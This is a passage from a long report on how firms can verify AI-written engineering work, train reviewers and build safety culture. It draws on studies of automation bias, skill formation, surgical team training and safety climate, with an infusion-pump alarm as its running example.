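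The model's first attempt passed the check. If it had failed three times, an engineer would have written the program and put it through the same check, and another failure would have stopped the work. Tan then judged separately whether the shape suited the analysis, a type C decision that the measurements could not settle. Of the 17 units of work, one was type A, six were type D and ten were type C.

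The record also showed that the software used for the run could not enforce the "High" reasoning setting that Tan's plan specified for the model. This did not affect the check, which would have applied the same standard to a program from any source.

For tasks that recur, Tan derives a condition for when the new process beats the old one. Let *P* be the share of AI results that the check accepts, and *q* the old process's error rate on those same tasks. Let *η* be the share of accepted results that break the written specification, and *γ* the share that meet it but fail the real requirement. If the fallback does as well as the old process on rejected tasks, the share of correct results rises by at least:

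*P* × (*q* − *η* − *γ*)

With a sound automatic check, *η* is zero. Suppose the check accepts 80% of results, engineers used to get 2% of those tasks wrong, and the specification misses a real problem in 3% of them. The reduction in bad results is then 0.8 × (0.02 − 0.03) = −0.008, which means eight more bad results per 1,000 tasks, even though every accepted result meets the specification.

The pump's late alarm belongs in *γ*. Under Tan's scheme, the manufacturer could treat the agent's code as type A, with automatic tests on every model of pump. The choice of 600 mmHg would be a separate type C decision, and a named person would have to record the reasons and evidence for it. Recording them might have prompted someone to ask about babies, but the framework doesn't guarantee it.

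Tan designed the framework, ran the example and made every human judgement in it. The example shows that one engineer can follow the framework, but not that it reduces failures, because Tan did not compare it with ordinary working methods.

### Ten engineers at four firms

Embedded software runs inside a machine, such as a car or an infusion pump, and often has to meet strict safety rules. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) held group interviews with ten senior engineers from four companies in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. They identified eleven emerging practices and fourteen challenges.

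Some companies now store shared instructions for their AI tools alongside the code, so engineers can review them and trace later changes. Others let an agent compile its code and correct the errors before a person sees it. The engineers still wanted a human in charge, and one said developers had to rewrite the AI's code rather than accept it as is.

The engineers' biggest long-term worry was certification. A carmaker may have to explain or repair its software ten years after release. One engineer said they could keep "the compiler from ten years ago, but not the LLM" (large language model). Another said they needed to store prompts and the exact identity of each model, but had no process for it. A model's supplier can also change or withdraw it at any time.

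The same prompt can produce different code each time, so even a perfect archive of prompts would not solve this. Archiving the code, its tests and the reasons for accepting it may be more useful. An engineer in ten years could then repeat the checks without the original model, as Tan's type A allows.

Sun and Staron chose participants who were already working on AI adoption, and they did not measure failures. Their study shows which rules companies adopting AI are trying, but not whether those rules reduce failures.

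People elsewhere are also using AI before the rules for it are ready. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. At one national ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI daily while the policies for it were still being written. Bosch and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the authority a company gives its AI should match the company's checks and oversight, and that a mismatch in either direction causes danger or needless delay.

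### Box-ticking

The UK's financial regulator examined about a million technology changes at financial firms. Approval boards had approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none in 2019, according to sysdesign-wiki's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023). The regulator questioned how effective such boards were.

sysdesign-wiki goes further and argues that a filter that passes everything is not a filter. That is too quick. If only 5% of changes are dangerous, a perfect board would approve 95% of them. Engineers may also prepare more carefully because they know a board will ask questions. But a board that has rejected nothing all year has no evidence that it can recognise a bad change. A company could test the board with planted faults, just as it could test code reviewers.

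AI agents can fill in forms as easily as they draft hazard analyses. A form is harder to fake if it asks for something a second person can check, such as the alarm delay measured on a named pump. An auditor can then repeat a small random sample of the measurements.

### Drift under deadline

Skipping a step can come to seem normal, as O-ring damage did at NASA. If skipping a check causes an incident once in 200 times, a team that skips it 50 times has a 78% chance of seeing no harm (0.995⁵⁰), in which case it will probably conclude that the check was a waste of time. Some Amazon teams had reportedly dropped a second review in this way before the company's outage of 5 March. Deadlines make skipping steps seem normal sooner, although how managers respond to deadlines depends partly on safety culture.

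Rules fixed in advance can limit this drift, as they did for Tan's wing spar. The highest stress that counted in the flange, the part along the beam's edge, was 246.5 megapascals, about half of the 469 at which the metal would start to deform permanently, so an engineer in a hurry would have passed it. But Tan had required the result to change by no more than 5% when the computer divided the beam into finer pieces. It changed by 25.9%, so it failed the check.

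The cause was a peak at the tip of the spar, where the load entered. Tan's rule had allowed for a misleading peak at the root but not at the tip. A later calculation that left out both ends gave a steady result, which suggested that most of the flange was fine. Tan still did not change the rule to make the run pass, and any improved rule would apply only to a new run.

A lock in the software can prevent some kinds of drift with less effort, but a company also needs an approved way to make changes quickly in an emergency. DORA advises making the normal process fast enough for emergency changes, so that people have no reason to bypass it.

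### Targets that distort the work

At the software company that told engineers to double their pull requests, the number did double, but the share of changes without any human review nearly tripled. An engineer in Sun and Staron's study said developers hesitated to try AI tools because learning them made them look less productive. In both cases, engineers had a reason to protect their productivity numbers, even if the work would have benefited from more care or experimentation.

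Safety metrics can fail in the same way. Suppose a team has ten failures in 100 changes and its manager sets a target failure rate of 5%. The team can ask an agent for 150 trivial changes, such as corrected spelling in comments. It then has ten failures in 250 changes, or 4%, and has met the target without preventing any failures. RedMonk notes that DORA's researchers have always objected to companies using their metrics as benchmarks, but managers do it anyway.

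The manager would do better to track the number of failures and the harm they cause as well as the percentage, and to keep all three out of pay reviews, because engineers who lose a bonus for every recorded failure have a reason to stop recording them.

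## Does training make people better at supervising AI-assisted work?

A procedure can send a change to a reviewer, but the reviewer still has to recognise any fault and speak up. Training might help with both. The best evidence that it prevents harm comes from teamwork training in surgery, and that evidence has gaps. Courses and warnings about AI's mistakes have had mixed results, mostly among medical staff and students. Meanwhile, working with AI can keep people from learning the skills they need to check it.

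Three kinds of training could have helped with the infusion pump. An engineer with enough technical skill would know that a higher pressure limit delays the alarm most at low flow rates. One who had studied how AI tools fail would put little trust in forty passing tests that the agent wrote itself. Teamwork training might help a junior engineer who had spotted the problem tell the product manager and keep asking until somebody answered.

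### Flight crews and operating rooms

In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members mentioned the falling fuel level but did not press the point. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. After this and similar accidents, airlines began to teach crew resource management, which trains captains to invite doubts and junior crew to state them plainly.

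It is hard to say how many crashes this training has prevented, because crashes are rare, aircraft have also improved, and airlines now train crews so widely that almost no untrained group is left for comparison.

The US Veterans Health Administration adapted the training for surgery. Each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could attend together. They learned to challenge one another about safety risks and to hold checklist-guided briefings before each operation and debriefings afterwards, also guided by a checklist. The programme's staff then coached each hospital by telephone for a year. Some teams said they had learned during a briefing that a patient was taking blood thinners or that equipment was missing.

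Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared 74 trained hospitals with 34 that had not yet had the training:

| | Trained | Not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, before | 17 | 15 |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, after | 14 | 14 |
| Fall in deaths | 18% | 7% |

This study has a stronger design than the eight-hospital checklist study because it had a comparison group. But regional directors chose when their hospitals trained, partly by how ready they were, so the order was not random. A hospital that is ready for change may improve even without training. The trained group also started with more deaths, and an unusually high rate tends to fall on its own.

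The difference between the 18% and 7% falls is uncertain. Deaths fell about 12% further in the trained hospitals, but if the two groups are independent, the published margins of error imply that the true figure could be anywhere from 25% further to 4% less. Neily and colleagues got a clearer result when they compared hospitals with similar characteristics, where the fall was about 50% greater with training. They also found 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations for each additional quarter in the programme, although the hospitals most ready for it may have started earliest.

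The periods did not fully match either. The untrained hospitals' figures ran from 2006 to 2007, while those for 32 of the trained hospitals ran from 2007 to 2008, so any general improvement in surgery in 2008 would look like an effect of training. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) also found fewer complications, but it used data from the same programme.

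Training probably saved some lives, though the study can't separate the course's effect from those of the briefings, checklists and coaching. A software team could copy the briefing by taking five minutes before an agent starts to discuss whom the change could harm and what would make them stop the work. But speaking up only helps if someone has a doubt, and nobody on the pump's team had one.

### Courses on how AI fails

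In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who have studied AI's weaknesses still accept its mistakes. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

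Physicians offered sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Participants didn't have to look at the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

The course did not make physicians immune to bad advice, but it may still have helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, and the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

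A later trial by the same team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 physicians trained in AI a similar task. Half also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each piece of advice, based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

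A signal about the specific case may therefore help people more than general knowledge that AI makes mistakes. But the researchers planted the errors, so there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to share them. The lights would probably work less well on natural mistakes, because different models often make the same ones.

### Warnings

Companies can warn their staff far more cheaply than they can train them. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had 186 medical students make diagnoses and then showed them different ones attributed to ChatGPT. Some of the students then saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The experiment is weak evidence about catching errors, because both diagnoses were plausible in every case. The students also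 rarely took the advice, so the warning had little over-reliance to correct.

Warnings worked better in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants sorted images of fictitious tissue by colour, with help from a simulated AI that kept making the same kind of mistake. People who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad suggestions less than people who read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also made participants less likely to keep repeating the AI's mistakes after its help stopped. But people who had both the AI and the warning made more errors than people who worked alone.

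Telling people to be suspicious of AI advice can backfire. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments in which people classified images with advice from an AI. Telling some of them to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice did not improve their accuracy and seems to have reduced it. People who can't tell good advice from bad may respond by rejecting more of both. Participants also reported more trust in the AI after its advice had got worse, so people may not notice when a tool deteriorates.

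*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites another experiment in which a warning lowered general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements. In Newman and colleagues' survey of software developers, 46% worried that over-reliance on AI was making reviews shallower. This was the only severe problem with AI-assisted review for which developers offered no helpful strategy.

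### Lessons about one model's mistakes

A course could instead teach which tasks a particular model gets wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for choosing what to teach. *Coverage* is the share of the model's errors that occur on a given type of task. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers on that type of task divided by the number of right ones. A lesson is most useful when both measures are high.

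On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo got five types of problem wrong at least a third of the time, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one such type, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may become too scattered to cover in a short course, and a lesson about an older model may mislead people who use a newer one.

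Stringham and colleagues then asked 20 people to predict when a model would fail on multiple-choice questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen improved, by a large margin on average. But they answered the same questions both times, and no comparison group repeated the test without the lesson. For questions about moral scenarios, the accuracy of their predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied lessons that did not fit.

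An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same teaching material and found that people working with the model did not get more answers right. The two results are compatible, because someone may know that a model is probably wrong and still be unable to work out the right answer. A reviewer in that position would distrust the agent's alarm code but not find the fault.

### Practice on planted bugs

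Programmers can also practise on faults that a teacher has planted. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, tried this with 917 students in an introductory course at the University of Auckland. Students described a short program in plain language and an AI model wrote it. If the code passed hidden tests, the system prompted the model for five versions with a realistic bug and showed the student the first one that ran but failed the tests. One buggy version counted every negative number twice.

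When students first came across a planted bug, 68% edited the code themselves and 31% wrote a new prompt. For bugs the AI had made itself, the figures were 45% and 52%. Students who edited the code repaired 92% of the planted bugs before prompting again, compared with 63% of the AI's own. The median repair of a planted bug changed only four characters.

Planted bugs therefore got students to work directly on code they might otherwise have avoided. But the higher success rate does not mean that students had learned more, because each planted bug was a small defect in an otherwise correct program. The study had no comparison group and did not test the students later. The students could also run the tests and see that the code was wrong, whereas a reviewer needs to notice faults when every test has passed.

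### The skills that AI-assisted work may prevent

Reviewers have to read code, understand the ideas behind it and work out why it fails. Engineers have usually learned these skills by writing code and fixing their own mistakes, which is the work they now give to AI.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could use a chat assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

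The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the researchers worked. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so the result does not suit its commercial interests.

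Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| Way of working | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
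| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked for explanations or worked through errors themselves scored about as well on the quiz as those without AI. But they chose how to work, and more curious or able programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The groups were also very small, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later.

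Other experiments suggest that AI's effect on learning depends on how people use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate performance but harmed later performance without it. The harm was mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. The paper also describes a 211-person experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, and most of it remained a week later. AI can evidently teach people, but engineers in a hurry are more likely to ask it for finished code than for explanations.

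Knowing about AI's weaknesses cannot replace knowledge of the subject. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave AI explanations to novice medical students in a trial of 111 people. Misleading explanations reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

Experienced developers seem to read AI-written code somewhat more carefully. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 developers and found a weak correlation (0.27) between years of experience and careful reading. Only a quarter said they read every line of the code before running it, and all but one had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. For some years, companies can rely on people who learned to program without AI. New engineers who only approve an agent's work may never acquire the same skills,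 and companies won't notice until they need them as senior reviewers.

### Test scores, detected faults and real failures

These studies measure success in different ways:

| Study | Measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz score after the task | Whether low scorers miss more faults at work |
| Stringham and colleagues | Predicting when a model will fail | Whether people can correct the failure |
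| Pădurean and colleagues | Repair of planted bugs | Whether students would notice a bug that passes the tests |
| Qazi and colleagues (2025) | Diagnosis despite planted errors | How untrained physicians would have done |
| Neily and colleagues | Deaths within 30 days of surgery | Which part of the programme helped |

Only Neily and colleagues counted real failures, and they had records of 182,409 operations. With fewer records, an engineering company would struggle to see an effect on serious accidents. Test scores are easy to collect but may not predict what a reviewer catches, so counting the faults reviewers find is the most practical measure for most companies. None of these trials tested whether a course helps working engineers find faults in AI-written changes.

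### A programme and a way to test it

The pump's manufacturer could start by training reviewers on its own product. They would calculate alarm delays by hand at several flow rates and watch a nurse set up a pump for a premature baby. Junior engineers would write and repair some code without an agent and have to explain any AI-written change before submitting it.

Lessons on AI's mistakes would use recent examples from the company's own agents, and trainers would replace the examples when the model changed. Teams would also rehearse situations in which a junior engineer stops a release that a senior manager wants, with the real managers taking part.

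Most of the course should be practice on realistic pull requests. Some would contain a planted fault that passes every test, including faults that come from a mistake in the request itself, like the pump's alarm limit. Others would be sound, because reviewers who know that every example is faulty need only decide where to look. After each one, the trainer would show reviewers any faults they missed and how they could have found them.

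To test the course, the company could train a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, then have both halves review new changes containing planted faults before training the rest. Suppose untrained reviewers catch 40% of the faults and the company hopes training will raise this to 55%. If each reviewer's attempt to catch a fault were independent of the others, the company would need about 173 attempts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ten faults per reviewer, each group would need 18 people.

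Some reviewers are better than others, so attempts by the same person are not independent and count for less, as the votes of the nine AI judges did. If each reviewer gets ten faults and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the company needs 1.9 times as many attempts (1 + 9 × 0.1), or 33 reviewers per group. A small company would have to run the test with other companies or accept detecting only a larger improvement.

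The company must also count how often reviewers object to sound changes. Suppose training raises the share of faults they catch from 40% to 55%, but also raises the share of sound changes they reject from 10% to 18%. A standard measure of how well people tell the two apart is:

*d*′ = *z*(share of faults caught) − *z*(share of sound changes rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *d*′ is 1.03 before training and 1.04 after. The reviewers have become more suspicious but hardly any better at recognising faults, and the company could have got the same result by telling them to object more often.

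Greater suspicion may still be worthwhile. In 1,000 changes containing 20 faults, these reviewers would catch 11 faults instead of 8, but would also raise about 78 more needless objections. Those extra objections could be acceptable for an infusion pump but not for a company's lunch menu.

Reviewers will probably look harder in an exercise than in their everyday work. The company could therefore plant a few faults in that work, after telling staff that it does so, and remove them before anyone merges the code. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Repeating the test after six months, with new faults and whatever model the engineers are then using, would show how much of the training's effect had lasted.

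## Does a good safety culture reduce accidents, and can it be measured?

Training can teach engineers how to object to a release, but whether they do so at work depends partly on how the last person who objected was treated. Workplaces where staff think managers take safety seriously tend to have fewer accidents, but the link is modest, and accidents also change what staff think. Most of the evidence concerns injuries to workers, not faults in what they make. Questionnaires measure safety climate, which is only an indirect indication of the underlying culture.

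### From Chernobyl to air traffic control

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) traces the term "safety culture" to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. An international advisory group concluded that formal procedures were not enough without the "creation and maintenance of a nuclear safety culture". US investigators of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had already said that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were "management problems", not hardware problems.

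Chernobyl's operators insisted they had followed the procedures. According to Kroll and colleagues, the plant had postponed a safety test by many hours, into the night, to keep supplying electricity to factories with end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The delay created a hazard that the late shift did not recognise.

Aviation took up the idea later. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) describes how a runway collision in Milan in 2001 and a mid-air collision over Lake Constance in 2002 changed minds in European air traffic control. Until then, the industry had thought good training, cockpit design and procedures were enough.

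Definitions of safety culture still vary, but a review from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists good communication, organisational learning and commitment from senior managers as its commonly accepted attributes.

### Four habits that could stop a failure

**Leadership commitment** means that managers sacrifice other goals for safety. If the infusion pump's release manager had once delayed a release because an engineer had doubts, the next engineer with doubts would have had a reason to mention them. Silicon Valley Bank did the opposite, according to Kroll and colleagues. When its own stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt it, its risk department changed the assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

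**Reporting without unfair blame** is often called just culture. Staff can admit an honest mistake without punishment, but they still answer for recklessness, such as deliberately disabling a safety lock. A nurse who set up a pump may not report a blocked line if she expects to be blamed for it. In AI-assisted work, the most useful admission may be "I approved that change without reading it", but few engineers will say so if they could lose their job for it.

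The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), which campaigns on nuclear safety, names Millstone and Davis-Besse as American nuclear plants where managers ignored workers or retaliated against them and severe safety problems followed. These examples were chosen from plants that had severe problems, so they can't show how often workers' fear of speaking up leads to such problems.

**Authority to stop work** requires more than permission to speak. Kroll and colleagues argue that it matters whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, instead of arguing about it each time. The pump's manufacturer could decide before the release that any report of a blocked line without a prompt alarm will halt the release until somebody has measured the delay. The release manager would then not have to weigh one nurse's report against praise from several adult wards.

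**Learning from near misses** uses events that could have caused harm but didn't. These are much more common than accidents. Suppose one late alarm in 50 injures a patient, and nurses report one in ten of the harmless ones. The chance that the manufacturer receives a report before the first injury is:

(0.98 × 0.1) ÷ (0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02) = 83%

If fear of blame cuts reporting to one in 100, the chance drops to 33%. Either way, someone at the manufacturer still has to read the report and act on it.

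### What a climate survey measures

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic control, developed a safety culture questionnaire with two British universities. It has 48 questions on eight topics, including management commitment, just culture, and staffing and equipment. Staff say whether they agree with statements such as "My colleagues are committed to safety". The researchers combine the answers on each topic into a score, then hold confidential workshops to find out the reasons for poor scores. Organisations in 33 European countries have taken part, most of them more than once.

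*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* compares safety climate to a person's mood and safety culture to their personality. The survey measures climate and the workshops give some idea of the culture, so a company that runs only the survey loses much of the method's value.

Even anonymous answers need interpretation. A large "neutral" share may mean that people are unsure, that the question doesn't apply to them, or that they would rather not say. Averages also hide small groups. If 180 of a company's 200 engineers say they would halt an unsafe release, the 90% looks healthy, but the other 20 may be the people who run releases.

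Surveys also miss hazards that nobody has noticed. The pump's developers could sincerely have given their company the highest safety ratings in the week they raised the alarm limit.

Some safety climate questionnaires include questions that do not concern the organisation's safety policies and practices. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) had four raters check 29 questionnaires for such questions. Half of the questionnaires that contained them asked how dangerous the job was. Asking about danger makes safety climate look more closely linked to injuries than it is, because roofers will report more danger and have more injuries than accountants, however good their managers are.

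A company could supplement the survey by observing what people do. It could tell staff that it will occasionally send realistic but invented fault reports through the normal channels, then time how long someone takes to act on each one. This would have been a fairly direct test of the inbox where the neonatal nurse's report sat.

### How closely climate and accidents are linked

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) pooled studies from industries such as construction, mining, manufacturing and health care. Across 27 samples with 27,639 people, an individual's view of the safety climate had a correlation of −0.14 with accidents and injuries, meaning that a better climate went with fewer accidents. When researchers averaged the views within each work group or organisation and compared groups, the correlation was −0.39, based on 13 samples and 421 groups.

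Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. With a correlation of −0.39, differences in climate statistically account for 15% of the variation in accidents between groups. Other factors, including chance, account for the remaining 85%. This does not mean that poor climate causes 15% of accidents, or that a perfect climate would prevent that many.

A comparison of two groups may be easier to picture. If climate and accident rates both roughly follow a normal curve, the group with the better climate has the lower accident rate with probability:

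½ + arcsin(0.39)/π = 63%

A coin toss would give 50%. For the individual correlation of −0.14, the shared variance is 2% and the probability is about 54%.

The group figure is larger partly because accidents are rare. Most people have none in a given year, so one person's record is a poor measure of how safely they work. Luck affects a group's record less. A correction for imperfect questionnaires also strengthens the correlation from −0.34, or 12% of the variance, to −0.39.

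Self-reporting may also distort these correlations. In the individual-level studies, 92% of the measures of safe behaviour and accidents came from the same people who rated the climate. Someone who dislikes their employer may answer both sets of questions negatively, which would create a false link. But the correlation between climate and accidents was stronger when researchers used medical or official records (−0.20 instead of −0.13 for individuals, and −0.42 instead of −0.21 for groups). Self-reporting therefore probably doesn't explain that correlation, though only two of the group samples used self-reported accidents. It is a bigger problem for the correlation of about 0.5 between climate and safe behaviour, because few of the individual-level studies had anyone else observe the behaviour.

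*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011), a separate meta-analysis, compared the effects of different working conditions. A supportive environment explained the most variance in every industry, whereas the most important pressure on workers differed between industries. The finding about supportive environments is therefore less likely to depend on one unusual kind of workplace.

Later papers often repeat these findings without adding to them. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) calls climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes, but it cites the earlier meta-analyses for this and itself studies what produces a good climate.

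### Do accidents spoil the climate?

A worker who sees a colleague break an arm may decide that the company doesn't care about safety. Many studies compared a climate survey with injuries from the months or years before it, and still treated climate as the cause. Beus and colleagues separated these from studies that surveyed people first and counted injuries afterwards. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke had made the same division but mixed individuals with groups:

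| Meta-analysis | Injuries first, climate later | Climate first, injuries later |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke (2006) | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| Beus and colleagues, group climate | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues, managers' commitment only | −0.22 | −0.30 |

In the second row, injuries predict later climate slightly better than climate predicts later injuries. Beus and colleagues call this difference very small, and the two estimates' margins of error overlap almost completely. The effect probably runs both ways, so a correlation from a single survey would mix the effect of climate on injuries with the effect of injuries on climate. A company that improved its climate score should therefore expect a smaller fall in injuries than the correlation suggests.

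The third row is the most useful for a company. Of the aspects of safety climate that Beus and colleagues could examine, managers' commitment to safety predicted later injuries most reliably. It was also the only aspect whose link with injuries had the same direction across the range of workplaces they estimated.

Surveying staff before counting injuries does not prove that safety climate prevents injuries. In a factory with old, dangerous machines, the machines may cause both unhappy staff this year and more injuries next year. Climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, perhaps because the climate had changed by then.

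Studies that follow the same workplaces over time have had mixed results. Morrow and colleagues describe a study by Zohar in which group climate predicted minor injuries over the next five months. In a five-year study by Neal and Griffin, safe behaviour predicted the next year's accidents but climate did not. Neal and Griffin attribute this to climate acting indirectly, by changing motivation and then behaviour. That is reasonable, but an indirect effect can easily weaken at each step.

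### When more reports mean fewer accidents

Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported. Workers feared discipline or losing a reward.

A better safety culture can increase the number of recorded incidents even as actual incidents fall, because staff report a larger share of them. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and its staff report a third of them, so it records 33. It then stops punishing people who report, and managers start to fix the problems they hear about. Incidents fall to 80, but staff now report half of them, so the company records 40.

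If this is common, the correlation between climate and recorded injuries understates the benefit of a good climate. But frightened workers could distort the result the other way by hiding injuries and giving the survey answers that managers want.

Managers could misuse the argument by treating every rise in reported incidents as a sign of honesty. They need at least one measure that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report. For software, automatic monitoring can record how long a service was down. For the pump, engineers could compare pressure readings with alarm times, if the pumps store both. If reports of harmless events rise while these measures improve, the rise is probably due to better reporting.

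### Sixty-three nuclear sites

Injuries to workers are a poor guide to whether a product or plant is safe, because a power station can have few injuries and still have a badly maintained reactor. Morrow and colleagues therefore compared safety culture with how well nuclear plants operated. They analysed 2,876 survey responses from 63 American sites, which covered 97% of the country's nuclear plants. They compared each site's average with eleven indicators, including unplanned reactor shutdowns, human errors and lost power production, both at about the time of the survey and a year later.

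Sites with better survey scores did better on several of these measures. Of the studies, this one is the closest to engineering work because it covers faults in a complex technical system. But with only 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, and 22 comparisons would produce about one such result by chance even if culture made no difference.

Some of the indicators also overlap with culture itself. NRC inspectors note whether a plant is slow to find and fix its problems, and the NRC counts the safety concerns people report to it. A low survey score and a critical inspection may therefore both reflect opinions of the same management. Unplanned shutdowns are more convincing evidence because they don't depend on an inspector's judgement. Reactor accidents are too rare to analyse, so they aren't among the indicators. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC,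 and Koves for the industry's own safety institute, so all three belonged to organisations that promote safety culture.

### Changing what supervisors do

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by changing safety practices in some groups and leaving others alone. The studies that Christian and colleagues pooled include one such experiment, which Zohar published in 2002. It covered 33 groups of equipment maintenance workers. Zohar gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety, based on interviews with the workers. Minor injuries fell and safety climate scores improved in the groups whose supervisors got the feedback.

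This experiment is better evidence of cause than any of the correlations. But it covered only 33 groups, counted minor injuries among maintenance workers, and changed one habit of supervisors rather than a whole culture.

Christian and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.46 between personnel practices and accidents, the strongest link with accidents in their comparison of groups. This result comes from three studies, and judging by the sample sizes, one of them is Zohar's experiment. The studies recorded whether an organisation had a practice in place, not how staff felt about it. They cover only 129 groups and organisations, and the true figure could be anywhere from −0.62 to −0.30.

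In a larger example, the surgical training in US veterans' hospitals changed how teams spoke to one another. Deaths fell afterwards, though the hospitals were not randomly assigned to the training.

### Can a company install a culture?

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as a tool that managers can deploy, citing Silbey's observation that engineers often talk about culture as if it were an operating system to install. In their view, culture grows out of an organisation's history and its distribution of power. It affects which actions seem legitimate, but somebody still has to act, and the organisation has to accept the cost.

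One of their examples is the official critic, whose job is to argue against a plan. Experiments have found that such critics have little effect when colleagues see the dissent as an exercise. A software company that appoints a "safety champion" with no power over releases should expect the same result. It may even be worse off, because managers can point to the champion as proof that someone has challenged the plan.

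The warning is persuasive, and leaders can't order staff to trust them. But they can stop docking bonuses for reported incidents, promote someone who halted a release, and write down who may halt the next one. Zohar's experiment suggests that such small changes can reduce injuries, whether or not they amount to a new culture.

Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Its main tool is an error budget. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the team delays new features. Senior managers can overrule the delay, but the process is deliberately awkward and requires a written analysis afterwards.

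The budget works because leaders agree to the limit before they know which release it will delay. This moves the argument to a time when nobody has a launch date to defend, though Kroll and colleagues don't think it removes office politics. The budget also suits the company's interests, since customers leave an unreliable service. Where safety costs money and brings no such return, Kroll and colleagues think pressure has to come from outside, such as from regulators.

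An error budget would not have revealed the pump's late alarm. The pumps were running all the time, so they would have used none of their 43 minutes of allowed downtime. The manufacturer would have needed a limit on the delay before an alarm.

### Production pressure and AI tools

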